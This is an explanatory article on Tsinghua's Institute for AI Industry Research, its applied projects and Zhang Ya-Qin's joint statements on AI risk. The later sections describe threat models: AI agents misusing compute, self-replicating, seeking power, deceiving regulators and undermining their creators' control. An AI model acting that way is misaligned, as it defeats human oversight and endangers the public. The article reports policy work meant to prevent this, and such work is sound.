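# The Tsinghua Institute for AI Industry Research and Zhang Ya-Qin's advocacy of AI safety

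## Zhang Ya-Qin and the institute he founded in 2020

The Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR, 清华大学智能产业研究院) is an applied research institute of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang Ya-Qin, an engineer and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded it on 1 December 2020 and was its dean until 2025. Its researchers work, often with companies, on self-driving vehicles, networked devices, medicine and large language models. Zhang is also one of the best-known people in China to warn of catastrophic risk from AI. He and three other scientists launched the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings held since October 2023 at which scientists from China, the West and elsewhere agree on joint statements. Zhang drew on his experience of corporate laboratories to build the institute, and the principles he gave it in 2020 dealt with more ordinary risks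 than the ones he warns of now.

### From corporate research to Tsinghua

Zhang first worked in digital video. The engineering society IEEE made him a fellow in 1997, when he was 31, and Tsinghua AIR said in a 2022 brochure that no one had received the title at a younger age. A year later he joined Microsoft, where he was the first chief scientist of the laboratory it was setting up in Beijing. He took over as the laboratory's director in 2000, and under him it became Microsoft Research Asia. Several of AIR's future senior researchers also worked there. He later became a corporate vice president at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond and chairman of Microsoft China.

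In 2014 he moved to Baidu as president. His duties included cloud computing, AI chips, self-driving cars, marketing and government relations, according to *Ya-Qin Zhang*, a profile by the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. The self-driving work mattered most for his later work. Baidu runs Apollo, an open software platform for self-driving cars, with an alliance of carmakers, chip firms and other suppliers around it. Zhang has chaired the alliance since 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, and he kept the position after leaving Baidu.

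Zhang retired from Baidu in October 2019. Qiu Yong, then Tsinghua's president, approached him straight away, according to 勃潺's *独家对话张亚勤*, a 2021 interview for the news site Huanqiu. On 31 December 2019 the university announced that Zhang would join as a chair professor and prepare the new institute. Its fields at that point were self-driving, AI for networked devices and brain-inspired computing, the technology site Jiqizhixin (机器之心) reported in *张亚勤正式加盟清华大学,任「智能科学」讲席教授* (2020). By the time AIR opened, healthcare had replaced brain-inspired computing. Zhang listed the fields as transport, the Internet of Things and healthcare in Xinhua's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020).

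### How Tsinghua divided its work on AI

At AIR's founding ceremony, Qiu Yong said Tsinghua wanted three "engines" for AI, one each for basic theory, international governance and industry, and that AIR was the last of the three, according to Tsinghua AIR's *AIR Establishment and Contract Signing Ceremony Was Held* (2021). Zhang, who was responsible for industry, described the same design on 18 December 2020 in a speech, which Tsinghua AIR published in full, to the university's first international forum on AI cooperation and governance. Zhang Bo and Zhang Yaoxue led academic research at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Tsinghua had opened in June 2018. The diplomat Fu Ying and the public-policy scholar Xue Lan led the governance institute, which dates from June 2020 and is now called the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), with Xue as its dean.

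Under this plan, Xue's institute would mainly study AI's effects on society and how states should govern it, while AIR would make the technology work in companies. The two were never strictly separate, and Tsinghua AIIG's *Ya-Qin Zhang* lists Zhang himself among I-AIIG's academic members. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu Ying also led, studies AI as a matter of security between states. Zhang did not name CISS in his speech, but he praised Fu's work with the Brookings Institution in Washington on the limits of military AI, "arguably the most difficult and critically important topic of all".

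Tsinghua has since added a College of AI to work on core theory and combine AI with other disciplines. The People's Daily's website, 人民网, reported that the college's first dean is Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Yao also chairs AIR's academic advisory committee.

### The 3R principles

In the same speech Zhang set out three rules for choosing and doing research at AIR, the 3R principles:

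- Responsive AI: researchers should pick technologies that society and industry need. Zhang's examples were models that predict pandemics, algorithms that speed up drug discovery, tools for personal health, and self-driving systems that save lives and reduce traffic.
- Resilient AI: researchers should make systems more transparent, explainable and robust. They should reduce bias and leaks in data, weaknesses in models, attacks on algorithms and security risks. Zhang also wanted new algorithms that use knowledge, causality and logic as well as large amounts of data and computing power.
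- Responsible AI: researchers should understand the consequences of what they build, including its possible misuse. Scientists, he said, tend to work on how to do a thing and ignore why they do it and what it is for. He asked them to put "ethics and value beyond the technology itself".

The dangers here are biased data, data leaks, fragile models, attackers and misuse. Elsewhere in the speech Zhang brought up privacy, face recognition, lost jobs and military use. He did not mention loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. He cited GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had released that year, only as an example of progress. To address the dangers he had in mind, he called for candid international discussion and for techniques such as federated learning (training a shared model while each owner keeps its data), computing on encrypted data, and differential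 privacy, which lets people share the features of a dataset without disclosing identities.

The earliest text of the principles is this speech, which Zhang gave fourteen months after leaving Baidu, though some accounts date them to his years at the company. A few weeks later, at the World Economic Forum's online meeting of January 2021, he said he had stated them in one of his first emails on starting the institute, according to Tsinghua AIR's transcript, which also places their origin at Tsinghua. From Baidu, he recalled chairing a company committee on privacy, security and data governance. Later accounts may have confused the committee's work with the principles.

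The committee shows what the 3R principles lack. Zhang told the January meeting that awareness of ethics was only a start, and that an organisation also needed a workflow, tools and a way of making decisions, "otherwise it won't get anywhere". At Baidu, specific employees had been accountable for managing data. The December speech sets out no comparable arrangements for AIR, such as a reviewer, a test that a project must pass or a point at which researchers should stop, so the 3R principles as published are a statement of intent.

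### Staff, money and companies

Zhang described to 勃潺 some working rules he set for the institute at the start. The team would stay small, AIR would not judge people by their output of papers, and it would develop technology jointly with companies and share the results. He wanted to work with companies partly because machine learning needs a lot of data, and he thought research without real data from industry had no foundation. After almost a year, he counted 15 professors and about 100 students.

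Zhang hired mainly people with industry experience. In its 2022 brochure, Tsinghua AIR said that 78% of its research team had front-line experience of industrial R&D. The brochure lists former employers beside many of the names: Microsoft for three of them, and Alibaba, ByteDance, JD, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime, Intel and the drone maker DJI. Wei-Ying Ma, the chief scientist, had been a vice president of ByteDance and head of its AI laboratory, and before that second in command at Microsoft Research Asia. AIR also recruited a separate staff to deal with companies. The five people it introduced in a June 2021 newsletter had worked for Microsoft, Huawei, Tencent, Apple, Google and Baidu, among others.

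The institute gets money in several ways, the simplest being contracts for defined pieces of work. Tsinghua AIR reported that the carmaker BYD signed one in October 2024 for a driver-assistance system that AIR would design and test on public roads, and that the video company Kuaishou signed another in November for research on image models. AIR also licenses patents. Tsinghua AIR's *Annual Report first half of 2022* mentions licences for federated learning and data protection to Yidu Cloud and Huakong Tsingjiao, which wanted to use medical data across institutions without exposing the data.

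Gifts give the researchers more freedom to choose their projects. Xiaomi's charitable foundation has supported nearly twenty projects that AIR chose itself. GDS, a company that operates data centres, has funded named chairs and posts for young scholars since 2021. The 2022 brochure showed one GDS professor. According to Tsinghua AIR, at least five members of the institute have now held the title, and in November 2025 GDS agreed to continue for another five years with more money. GDS is also a research client, which ties it more closely to the institute than its gifts alone would. Since 2022 it has worked with AIR on the energy use of its data centres.

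On 6 June 2024, AIR opened an innovation centre in Wuxi, an industrial city near Shanghai, with the city government and Tsinghua's applied-technology institute there. According to AIR, the centre's tasks are to attract talent, incubate companies and bring AI into the city's transport, medicine and networked devices. A senior university official chairs the management committee, and a vice mayor is his deputy. The committee approves the yearly plan and budget.

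The institute's work also leaves the university through spin-off companies. Zijing Zhikang, which AIR incubated in Wuxi in September 2024, is to turn the institute's simulated hospital into a medical service. Staff also hold posts in other firms. According to AIR's list of its people, Ma co-founded the drug-discovery company Helixon, Zaiqing Nie is a chief scientist of the biomedical company PharMolix, and Guyue Zhou is chief scientist of DISCOVER Robotics. People also join AIR from industry. Chen Yilun came from Huawei to work on robotics at AIR and ran the Wuxi centre before leaving in 2025. By September he had returned to sign a research agreement with AIR as chief executive of the robotics start-up TARS. His co-founder, Li Zhenyu, had signed Baidu's contract with AIR at the founding ceremony five years earlier.

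### The ByteDance centre as an example

Joint research centres are larger and last longer than single contracts. By mid-2021 AIR had set up or was preparing four, with Baidu, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the life-science arm of the China Resources group and the telecoms software company AsiaInfo. Tsinghua's biggest partnerships of this type follow a standard pattern. In Tsinghua University's *Joint Research Institutes*, the company provides the research funds, new equipment and a few researchers, while the university provides most of the researchers and some existing equipment. A committee with leaders from both sides distributes the funds and selects the projects.

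AIR's centre with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, works along similar lines. The two opened it in October 2024 as SIA Lab, to research large language models. ByteDance (2024) quoted Zhang as saying at the launch that AIR's researchers would explore basic and frontier technology, and the company would bring "user scenarios, data, computing power, and engineering". Neither side named a sum. The computing power may be worth more to a university group than cash, since few academics can afford to train large models.

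The joint center's director is Zhou Hao, an associate professor at AIR, and its joint director is Wang Mingxuan of ByteDance's model team, according to Tsinghua AIR's *AIR established the Joint Research Center for Scalable Large Model Intelligence Technology* (2024). Zhou used to manage research teams at ByteDance. A management committee oversees the two directors. At its second meeting, on 10 November 2025, Zhou reported on the first year and the committee decided to keep the focus on the core technology of large models in the next period.

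The first year's results were a method for training language models by reinforcement learning (DAPO), a language model that generates text by diffusion, and an agent for very long documents. The team released DAPO's code and data openly, so ByteDance's competitors could use them too. All three results improve models' capabilities or efficiency. Zhou did not present any safety research among the results, though the centre may be doing some.

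A centre of this kind runs for a set period, and the partners then decide whether to renew it. The AsiaInfo centre was in its fifth period by September 2025. The centre with the Beijing Academy held a closing review in August 2025, after more than three years, and both sides said they would keep working together on drug discovery.

### The change of dean in 2025

Zhang no longer runs AIR. Yang Liu, executive dean since 2020, became dean in 2025, according to his official profile, Tsinghua AIR's *Yang Liu*. Tsinghua AIR's *Ya-Qin Zhang* (2025), a notice of a speech, still called Zhang dean on 6 June, as did the institute's newsletter for the first half of the year. The newsletter for the second half lists Liu as dean and Zhang as founding dean, so the handover took place between July and December. Zhang was still director of the Wuxi centre in October, and in November he received the British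 science minister, Patrick Vallance, on AIR's behalf.

The new dean, Yang Liu, has the same name as a former colleague, including the Chinese characters (刘洋). The dean is a computer scientist who made his reputation in machine translation, has taught at Tsinghua since 2011 and now works on language models and their use in medicine. The other Yang Liu trained as a chemical engineer at Tsinghua and Princeton, led a research team at the online bank WeBank, and was an associate professor at AIR from 2021 to 2025. She worked on federated learning and wrote the institute's early papers on sharing medical data without exposing them.

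## What the institute has built, 2021 to 2026

AIR's best-known projects are in self-driving (begun in 2021), data-centre cooling (2022), biomedicine (2023) and a simulated hospital (2024). Only the cooling project has a published comparison from live operation. The other results come from recorded data, benchmarks or simulation, apart from some early figures from hospitals.

### Roadside sensors for self-driving cars

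A car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) cannot detect what is behind a solid object. If a pedestrian walks into the road from behind a stopped bus, the car's sensors detect her only once she has passed the edge of the bus, and by then the car may be too close to stop. In vehicle-infrastructure cooperation, a roadside unit with a clear view of her from across the intersection sends her position to the car. The car's computer converts that position into the car's own coordinates, and the car can brake before its own sensors detect her.

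AIR and Baidu announced a project of this kind, Apollo Air, in 2021, in which the car was to drive using only roadside sensors and none of its own. Other researchers lacked data for such work because no public dataset had real recordings of the same traffic from both a car and the roadside. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2022) provided one in *DAIR-V2X*. Their test car drove through 28 Beijing intersections equipped with sensors. The full dataset has 71,254 lidar frames and as many camera images, about 40% of them from the roadside. Annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

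The team then compared two ways of combining the views. In late fusion, the car and the roadside unit detect objects separately, and the unit sends only its bounding boxes, which the car matches with its own. In early fusion, the roadside unit sends its whole lidar scan, and one detector works on the merged scan. Early fusion keeps more information but requires sending about 4,000 times as much data, or roughly 110 megabits per second for each car at ten frames a second.

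Delay is the other difficulty. At 60 km/h a car moves about 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second, the time between two lidar frames. In the bus example, the approaching car loses that much braking distance for every frame of delay. Delay also puts other moving vehicles in the wrong place. The test accepts a box only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the space the two cover together. For a car 4.5 metres long, an error of 1.7 metres along its length reduces that share to about 46%, so the test counts an otherwise accurate detection as a miss.

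The scores below are for lidar. They run from 0 to 100 and rise as a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

| Information used | No delay | One frame late | Two frames late | Bytes sent per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's own lidar | 31.3 | – | – | 0 |
| Car's lidar and roadside boxes | 41.9 | 40.2 | 35.3 | about 340 |
| The same, corrected for motion | – | 40.8 | 36.7 | about 500 |
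| Car's and roadside lidar merged | 50.0 | 47.5 | – | about 1.4 million |

The motion correction estimates each object's speed from two successive roadside frames and moves its box to the object's estimated current position. This recovers only part of the loss, but the car still does better with roadside boxes that are two frames old than it does alone.

The design of the test guarantees some of this gain. Its list of true objects includes those that only the roadside sensors could detect, so a car without their help could never get a full score. That is a fair way to measure blind spots. But the scores come from recordings, and no car braked or steered based on the results, so the test doesn't measure how many collisions such a system would prevent.

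The dataset has lasted well. *ViCo3D* (2026), a paper on combining lidar from vehicles and roadsides, still uses it as a main benchmark.

### Cooling a data centre without experimenting on it

Cooling uses 30 to 40% of the electricity in a typical data centre. Air-cooling units in the server rooms cool the air with chilled water and blow it towards the racks with fans. Each unit has two settings, the fan speed and how far the water valve opens. Most operators give each unit a simple controller that reacts to nearby sensors, and engineers tune these controllers cautiously. A system that set all the units together could waste less electricity, but in a room with 11 units it would have to choose 22 settings every few minutes, based on about 80 measurements.

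In reinforcement learning, a program normally solves such problems by trying a setting, receiving a score and adjusting. In a working data centre, some of the trials would overheat customers' servers, and simulators do not reproduce the heat in a real room closely enough to replace real trials. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used only records from the old controllers.

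Learning from records has a trap of its own. The program estimates a value Q(s, a) for each situation s and setting a, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on. It improves the estimate with a rule of this form:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the situation that followed, a′ is the setting the program would choose there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The records contain only the cautious settings of the old controllers. For a setting that nobody tried, such as very slow fans under a heavy load, the estimate is a guess. Some guesses are too high, and the program tends to choose those because it looks for the highest value. The rule then copies the error into the values of earlier situations. A live trial would expose the mistake, but the program has only a fixed set of records to learn from.

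The AIR team's method has three parts:

1. A reward that falls as the units use more energy, and falls steeply when the air gets too warm. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so running a fan 10% slower cuts its power by about 27%.
2. A model of the room as a network, with links between neighbouring sensors and between sensors and the units that affect them. The model learns to predict one step forwards and one step backwards in time, and training penalises it if the two do not cancel out. This makes it harder for the model to fit accidents in a small dataset.
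3. A control rule that seeks high value but pays a penalty for straying from the recorded settings, and another where its choices fail the forwards-and-backwards check.

GDS, the data-centre company that also funds posts at AIR, let the team run the system in two rooms of a commercial data centre during 2024, first on four units in each room, then on six, and finally on all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours, the system reduced the units' energy use relative to that of the servers by 14 to 21%, and the temperature never exceeded the safety limit.

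The percentage covers only the air-cooling units in the rooms, not the chillers and cooling towers that supply the cold water. The system saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves a little further, so some of the load may have moved to equipment outside the measurement. In the first room, the units' average power fell from about 24.5 to 19.7 kilowatts, a saving equal to about 1% of the more than 550 kilowatts the servers drew.

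The size of the reduction also depends on which dates are compared. The largest reductions, 20 and 21%, come from comparing the new system in October and November with the old controllers in May. Comparisons within a single week in May gave 14 to 18%. The most convincing test ran for four weeks in one room, with the new system controlling four units for the first two weeks and the old controllers for the next two. The new system used less energy at every level of server load. GDS employees co-wrote the paper and GDS paid for part of the work, but the paper reports the measurements in enough detail for readers to make these comparisons themselves.

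In July 2025 a review panel at the Shanghai AI Laboratory approved a wider project on green computing that included the cooling work, and found savings well above target, according to Tsinghua AIR. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites the result in its review of earlier methods. According to the same paper, an earlier claim of a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

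### Molecules, proteins and text

*BioMedGPT* (2023) links the structures of molecules and the amino acid sequences of proteins to written biomedical knowledge. The team first gave a language model further training on biomedical documents. Separate networks, called encoders, turn a molecule or a protein into a list of numbers, and the team trained the system to map those lists into the space in which the language model represents words. A user can then supply a molecule and ask about it in ordinary language. AIR released the 10-billion-parameter model for anyone to download. The paper leaves better evaluation, interpretability and safety measures to future work.

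OpenBioMed, the software side of the same effort, is an open-source library of such models. It includes tools for preparing data and running common tasks, so a laboratory can use the models without building everything itself.

DrugCLIP deals with the narrower problem of finding which molecules in a huge library might fit a given pocket on the surface of a protein. Most drugs work by fitting into such a pocket. The standard method, docking, simulates the fit for each pair of molecule and pocket, which is slow. Machine-learning models that predict binding strength are faster, but they rely on laboratory measurements, which are scarce.

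*DrugCLIP* (Gao, Qiang et al., 2023) turned the task into a search. One encoder converts protein pockets into lists of numbers and another does the same for molecules. Training moves the lists of a known binding pair closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The training data need to show only which pairs bind, not how strongly. To screen a library, a laboratory encodes every molecule once and stores the results. For each new protein, it encodes the pocket and ranks the molecules by how similar their lists are to the pocket's.

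DrugCLIP is fast because it encodes molecules and pockets separately. To screen a million molecules against 100 pockets, docking needs 100 million simulations, while DrugCLIP needs 1,000,100 encodings and 100 million simple arithmetic comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that DrugCLIP also beat docking and earlier learned models on standard benchmarks, especially for proteins it had not been trained on. Highly ranked molecules must still be tested in the laboratory, where most candidates fail. AIR has kept looking for industrial partners in this field, and in September 2025 it held a joint research day with the drug company AstraZeneca.

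### Agent Hospital in simulation

Language models learn medicine mostly from text, whereas doctors also learn from years of cases. Real cases are private, and hospitals often do not find out whether a treatment worked. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) replaced real cases with a simulation in which language models play the patients, nurses and doctors. Each is an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out tasks rather than only answering questions. Yang Liu, now AIR's dean, led the project, and Zhang advised it and coauthored the paper.

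The simulation begins with a disease, such as shingles, one of the paper's examples. A language model uses a medical reference work to invent a suitable patient, in this case a man of 55 who once had chickenpox, and then his symptoms and test results. Another agent checks that the details fit the reference work. The doctor agent receives the history and symptoms without the name of the disease. It orders tests, makes a diagnosis and recommends a treatment. Because the program selected the disease at the start, it can mark the answer without a human expert.

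The language model behind the doctor never changes. What grows is its notes:

- After a correct answer, the system stores the case.
- After a mistake, the doctor agent compares its answer with the right one and writes a general rule to avoid the error. The system tests the rule on other questions and discards it if it fails.
- For each new patient, the system looks up the most similar cases and the most relevant rules and adds them to the doctor agent's instructions.

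After practising on up to 20,000 simulated patients in each of 21 clinical departments, the doctor agents improved their accuracy from 76.98% to 95.31% in diagnosis and from 66.14% to 98.76% in choosing tests. The team tested them on new simulated patients generated by the same process from the same reference material. Real patients forget symptoms, have several illnesses at once and do not always match textbook descriptions, so the figures show mainly that the agents learned the simulation. The size of the gain also depends on the simulation. In *OpenHospital* (2026), a different simulated hospital, practice raised diagnostic accuracy from 48.11% to only 57.34%.

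Li and colleagues called their second test an evaluation in the real world, but it used no patients either. It was MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing examination. They ran the method on four OpenAI models:

| Model | Alone (%) | With the method (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.29 | 74.31 | 16.02 |
| GPT-4 | 78.16 | 89.71 | 11.55 |
| GPT-4o | 88.22 | 92.22 | 4.00 |
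| o1-preview | 95.05 | 96.15 | 1.10 |

The 96% result therefore comes much more from the underlying model than from practice in the simulated hospital. Stronger models had less to gain, partly because the examination leaves them little room to improve. The examination also gives all the relevant facts at once, which a patient does not. *AgentClinic* turned MedQA problems into consultations in which the model had to ask for information, and accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its original level.

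### Agent Hospital with real patients

Tsinghua University inaugurated its AI Agent Hospital on 26 April 2025. In May, China Daily (2025) reported that early trials by the spin-off Zijing Zhikang, known in English as Tairex, suggested that the AI doctors diagnosed more efficiently than human ones. *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny* (Wei, 2026) reported that by February 2026 trials were under way in six hospitals in Beijing and two in Guangxi, and that the developers had opened them to the public. Patients could enter symptoms and upload old test results before a visit. An 80-year-old patient told Wei that the system left her better prepared, but she wondered who would be liable if its advice did harm.

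The most detailed figures come from Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, where the agent listens to the consultation, drafts the record, and suggests tests, a diagnosis and treatment for the doctor to decide on. According to 北京日报's *已开设26个科室，清华AI医院越来越“聪明”* (2026), more than 40 doctors were using it by July, and one neurologist had used it with over 1,400 patients. Doctors' efficiency had risen by 30%, and after working on 200 cases with an agent, they accepted more than 90% of its suggestions. Liu said the system was still in targeted testing. In October, Tairex launched a version in which agents from several specialties advise together. It advertised 54 AI doctors and the MedQA score of 96%, according to 马's *医生决策、AI当“分身团队”，能否破局医疗资源不均* (2026).

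These results come from real clinics, but they measure time and how often doctors accepted the advice. Science and Technology Daily (2026) traced the 30% figure to records of how long outpatient visits took. Faster paperwork is useful, and the neurologist said he used the time to answer more of his patients' questions. A high acceptance rate is harder to interpret, since doctors may accept advice because it is good or because they have stopped checking it. No published clinical trial has yet shown whether Agent Hospital's patients recover better or suffer fewer errors than other patients.

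A trial of a different system in Kenya gives an idea of what that would take, and suggests that an assistant can be safe without making much difference to patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a language-model assistant. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the assistant and 2.0% without it. The adjusted estimate favoured the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant.

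### Robots, language models and private data

X-VLA is a model that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. In October 2025 it won the manipulation contest at IROS, a leading robotics conference. The contest had drawn 431 teams. DAPO, the training method from the joint centre with ByteDance, makes reinforcement learning more efficient, partly by skipping problems that the language model always solves or always fails, because it learns nothing from identical scores. In AIR's work on federated learning, hospitals or companies exchange only changes to the shared model.

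### How much of this is safety research

Very little of what the institute has built concerns safety, if safety means keeping advanced AI under human control. None of the projects above has that as its aim. In the cooling paper, "safety" means keeping the air in front of the servers below a set temperature. Federated learning protects privacy, and roadside sensors may prevent accidents. All of this fits the 3R principles of 2020.

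Some of AIR's other research deals more directly with control. Xianyuan Zhan, who led the cooling work, also helped develop general methods of safe reinforcement learning. One of them, FISOR, first identifies the situations in which a controller can stay within its limits, and pursues reward only in those. Liu and other AIR researchers worked with DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, on a reward model, a system that scores a language model's answers during training. Their model writes out its criteria and a critique before it gives a score. Better scoring can help developers train models to do what people intend, but it also makes the models more capable, which is reason enough for a company to fund it.

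The clearest case is a policy paper, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which Zhan wrote with 12 others, none of them from Tsinghua. It came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants and deals with AI agents that take over the work of developing AI. The paper argues that by the time agents do most of a developer's research and engineering, its staff should still understand how the company trains and tests its systems, and should be able to detect agents that misuse its computers, for example by starting training runs without permission. Before agents can rapidly bring AI to catastrophic capabilities, developers should also be ready to inform their governments of the dangers and to stop people or AI systems from stealing the software. The two lead authors work at Redwood Research and the Safe AI Forum, both outside China, so the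 paper is evidence of one AIR researcher's interest in the subject rather than of a safety programme at the institute.

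## The joint statements on AI risk that Zhang has signed since 2023

Zhang has advocated AI safety mostly outside the institute's research, by signing statements with other scientists. The first, in May 2023, was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. Its signatories wanted the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. It proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) count the statement among the events that made AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though secondary to economic growth.

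### Oxford and Beijing: the five red lines

The IDAIS meetings introduced concrete measures. Zhang convened the first with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Tsinghua AIR, more than 20 scientists and governance experts met from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Zhang is the fourth signatory listed in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release by Russell's research centre.

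The signatories wrote that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They asked governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. If a system crossed a red line, a limit that no AI system may pass, every copy would have to be shut down at once. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In the release, Zhang called it "crucial for governments and AI corporations to invest heavily" in safety research.

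The Oxford statement left the red lines undefined. At the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the scientists agreed on five, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- Replication and improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build others as capable as itself, without people's explicit approval and help.
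- Power: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

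The red line on deception protects the others, because a model that can hide its abilities can also pass tests meant to detect them. Most of the red lines concern what a system can do, so a regulator could in principle check for a breach before release. But the words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" don't set exact limits, and the signatories accepted that researchers still had to turn the red lines into tests.

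They also proposed a sanction that the Oxford statement lacked, which would deny a country access to global markets unless an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. IDAIS lists Zhang among the signatories, along with the head of research at ByteDance and the chairman of AsiaInfo. Both companies are corporate partners of AIR.

### The paper in Science

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, gives the reasoning behind such demands at greater length. Its 25 authors include Zhang, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Xue Lan, the head of Tsinghua's AI governance institute.

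Their argument starts from the fact that companies are building systems that pursue goals by themselves. AI progress need not stop at human ability, and software can work faster than people and run as a huge number of copies. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system has the goals its makers intended. One with the wrong goals could win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself to other servers. People might notice too late to stop it, which the authors called "an irreversible loss of human control". They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

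The authors repeated the call to spend a third of research budgets on safety. Because nobody knows how fast AI will advance, they proposed that governments write rules now that take effect when models reach certain abilities and relax if progress slows. They wanted companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures for specific dangerous abilities. For exceptionally capable models, they said governments should be ready to license development, limit what the systems may do on their own, and halt work on them. They also proposed making developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented.

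### Venice and Shanghai

The third meeting, in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, dealt with the institutions needed to carry this out. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies together, with incident reports, contingency plans and agreed warning signs. Before releasing any model above a set level of capability, a developer would need a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists. Early-warning thresholds would be set below the red lines, so that scrutiny became stricter before a model reached a red line.

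The Venice signatories also wanted governments and charities to fund research on ways to verify safety claims made by developers or other states, such as independent audits and mechanisms built into AI chips. Any agreement between the United States and China would depend on this research, since neither is likely to accept limits if it cannot tell whether the other is keeping to them. Futurism criticised the statement as vague about the risks, and the text does contain much more about institutions than about how a catastrophe would happen.

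Whether Zhang signed the Venice statement is uncertain. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) places him at the meeting as one of the conveners, but he is not on IDAIS's list of signatories. The only Zhang on that list is Zhang HongJiang, who was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and has been a visiting professor at AIR. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a directory on the nonprofit FAR.AI's website, lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a Venice signatory, but it also credits other people with signatures that are missing from the IDAIS lists.

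He did sign at the fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Earlier statements had treated loss of control as a future danger, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already had "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". In its newsletter *Special Edition*, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, interpreted this as a sign of greater urgency and found much of the rest familiar. The signatories again asked for safety tests and red lines, but now wanted red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the standards. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design rather than through safeguards added afterwards.

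### London: attackers with AI

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Zhang among the signatories. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in English and Chinese. The statement is narrower than the earlier ones. It deals mainly with people who use AI to attack others, and addresses loss of control only at the end.

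Its central forecast was that, within a year, individuals and groups with minimal capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. Attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies or power grids used to require specialists who could spend weeks finding and exploiting a software flaw. Some frontier systems can now do this work in hours, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anyone with access to one of these systems can use it against many targets at once.

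The signatories thought that some damage was already likely because governments had prepared too late. The official Chinese text is a little stronger and calls some damage hard to avoid. The official English text puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese text puts them at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither text shows how the figures were calculated, so they are best taken as rhetoric.

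The forecast period ends in April 2027. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) summarised a discussion in which experts broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been incremental. Criminals and state hackers still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws, because these methods worked and were profitable. The London forecast is about what attackers could do rather than what they actually do, and criminals may still prefer old methods when they have new ones. Officials have since moved closer to the scientists' view. Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk* reports that on 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was lowering barriers for malicious actors and could reshape cyber capabilities within months.

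Under the most specific proposal, governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before a new model is released. If a model reached such a level, its developer would delay general release and give early access to vetted defenders, who could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had it. After release, the developer would verify users' identities and watch for misuse. Earlier statements had left much of this to each country's own rules. The London signatories asked for "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but did not set the levels, the length of a delay or the penalty for ignoring one.

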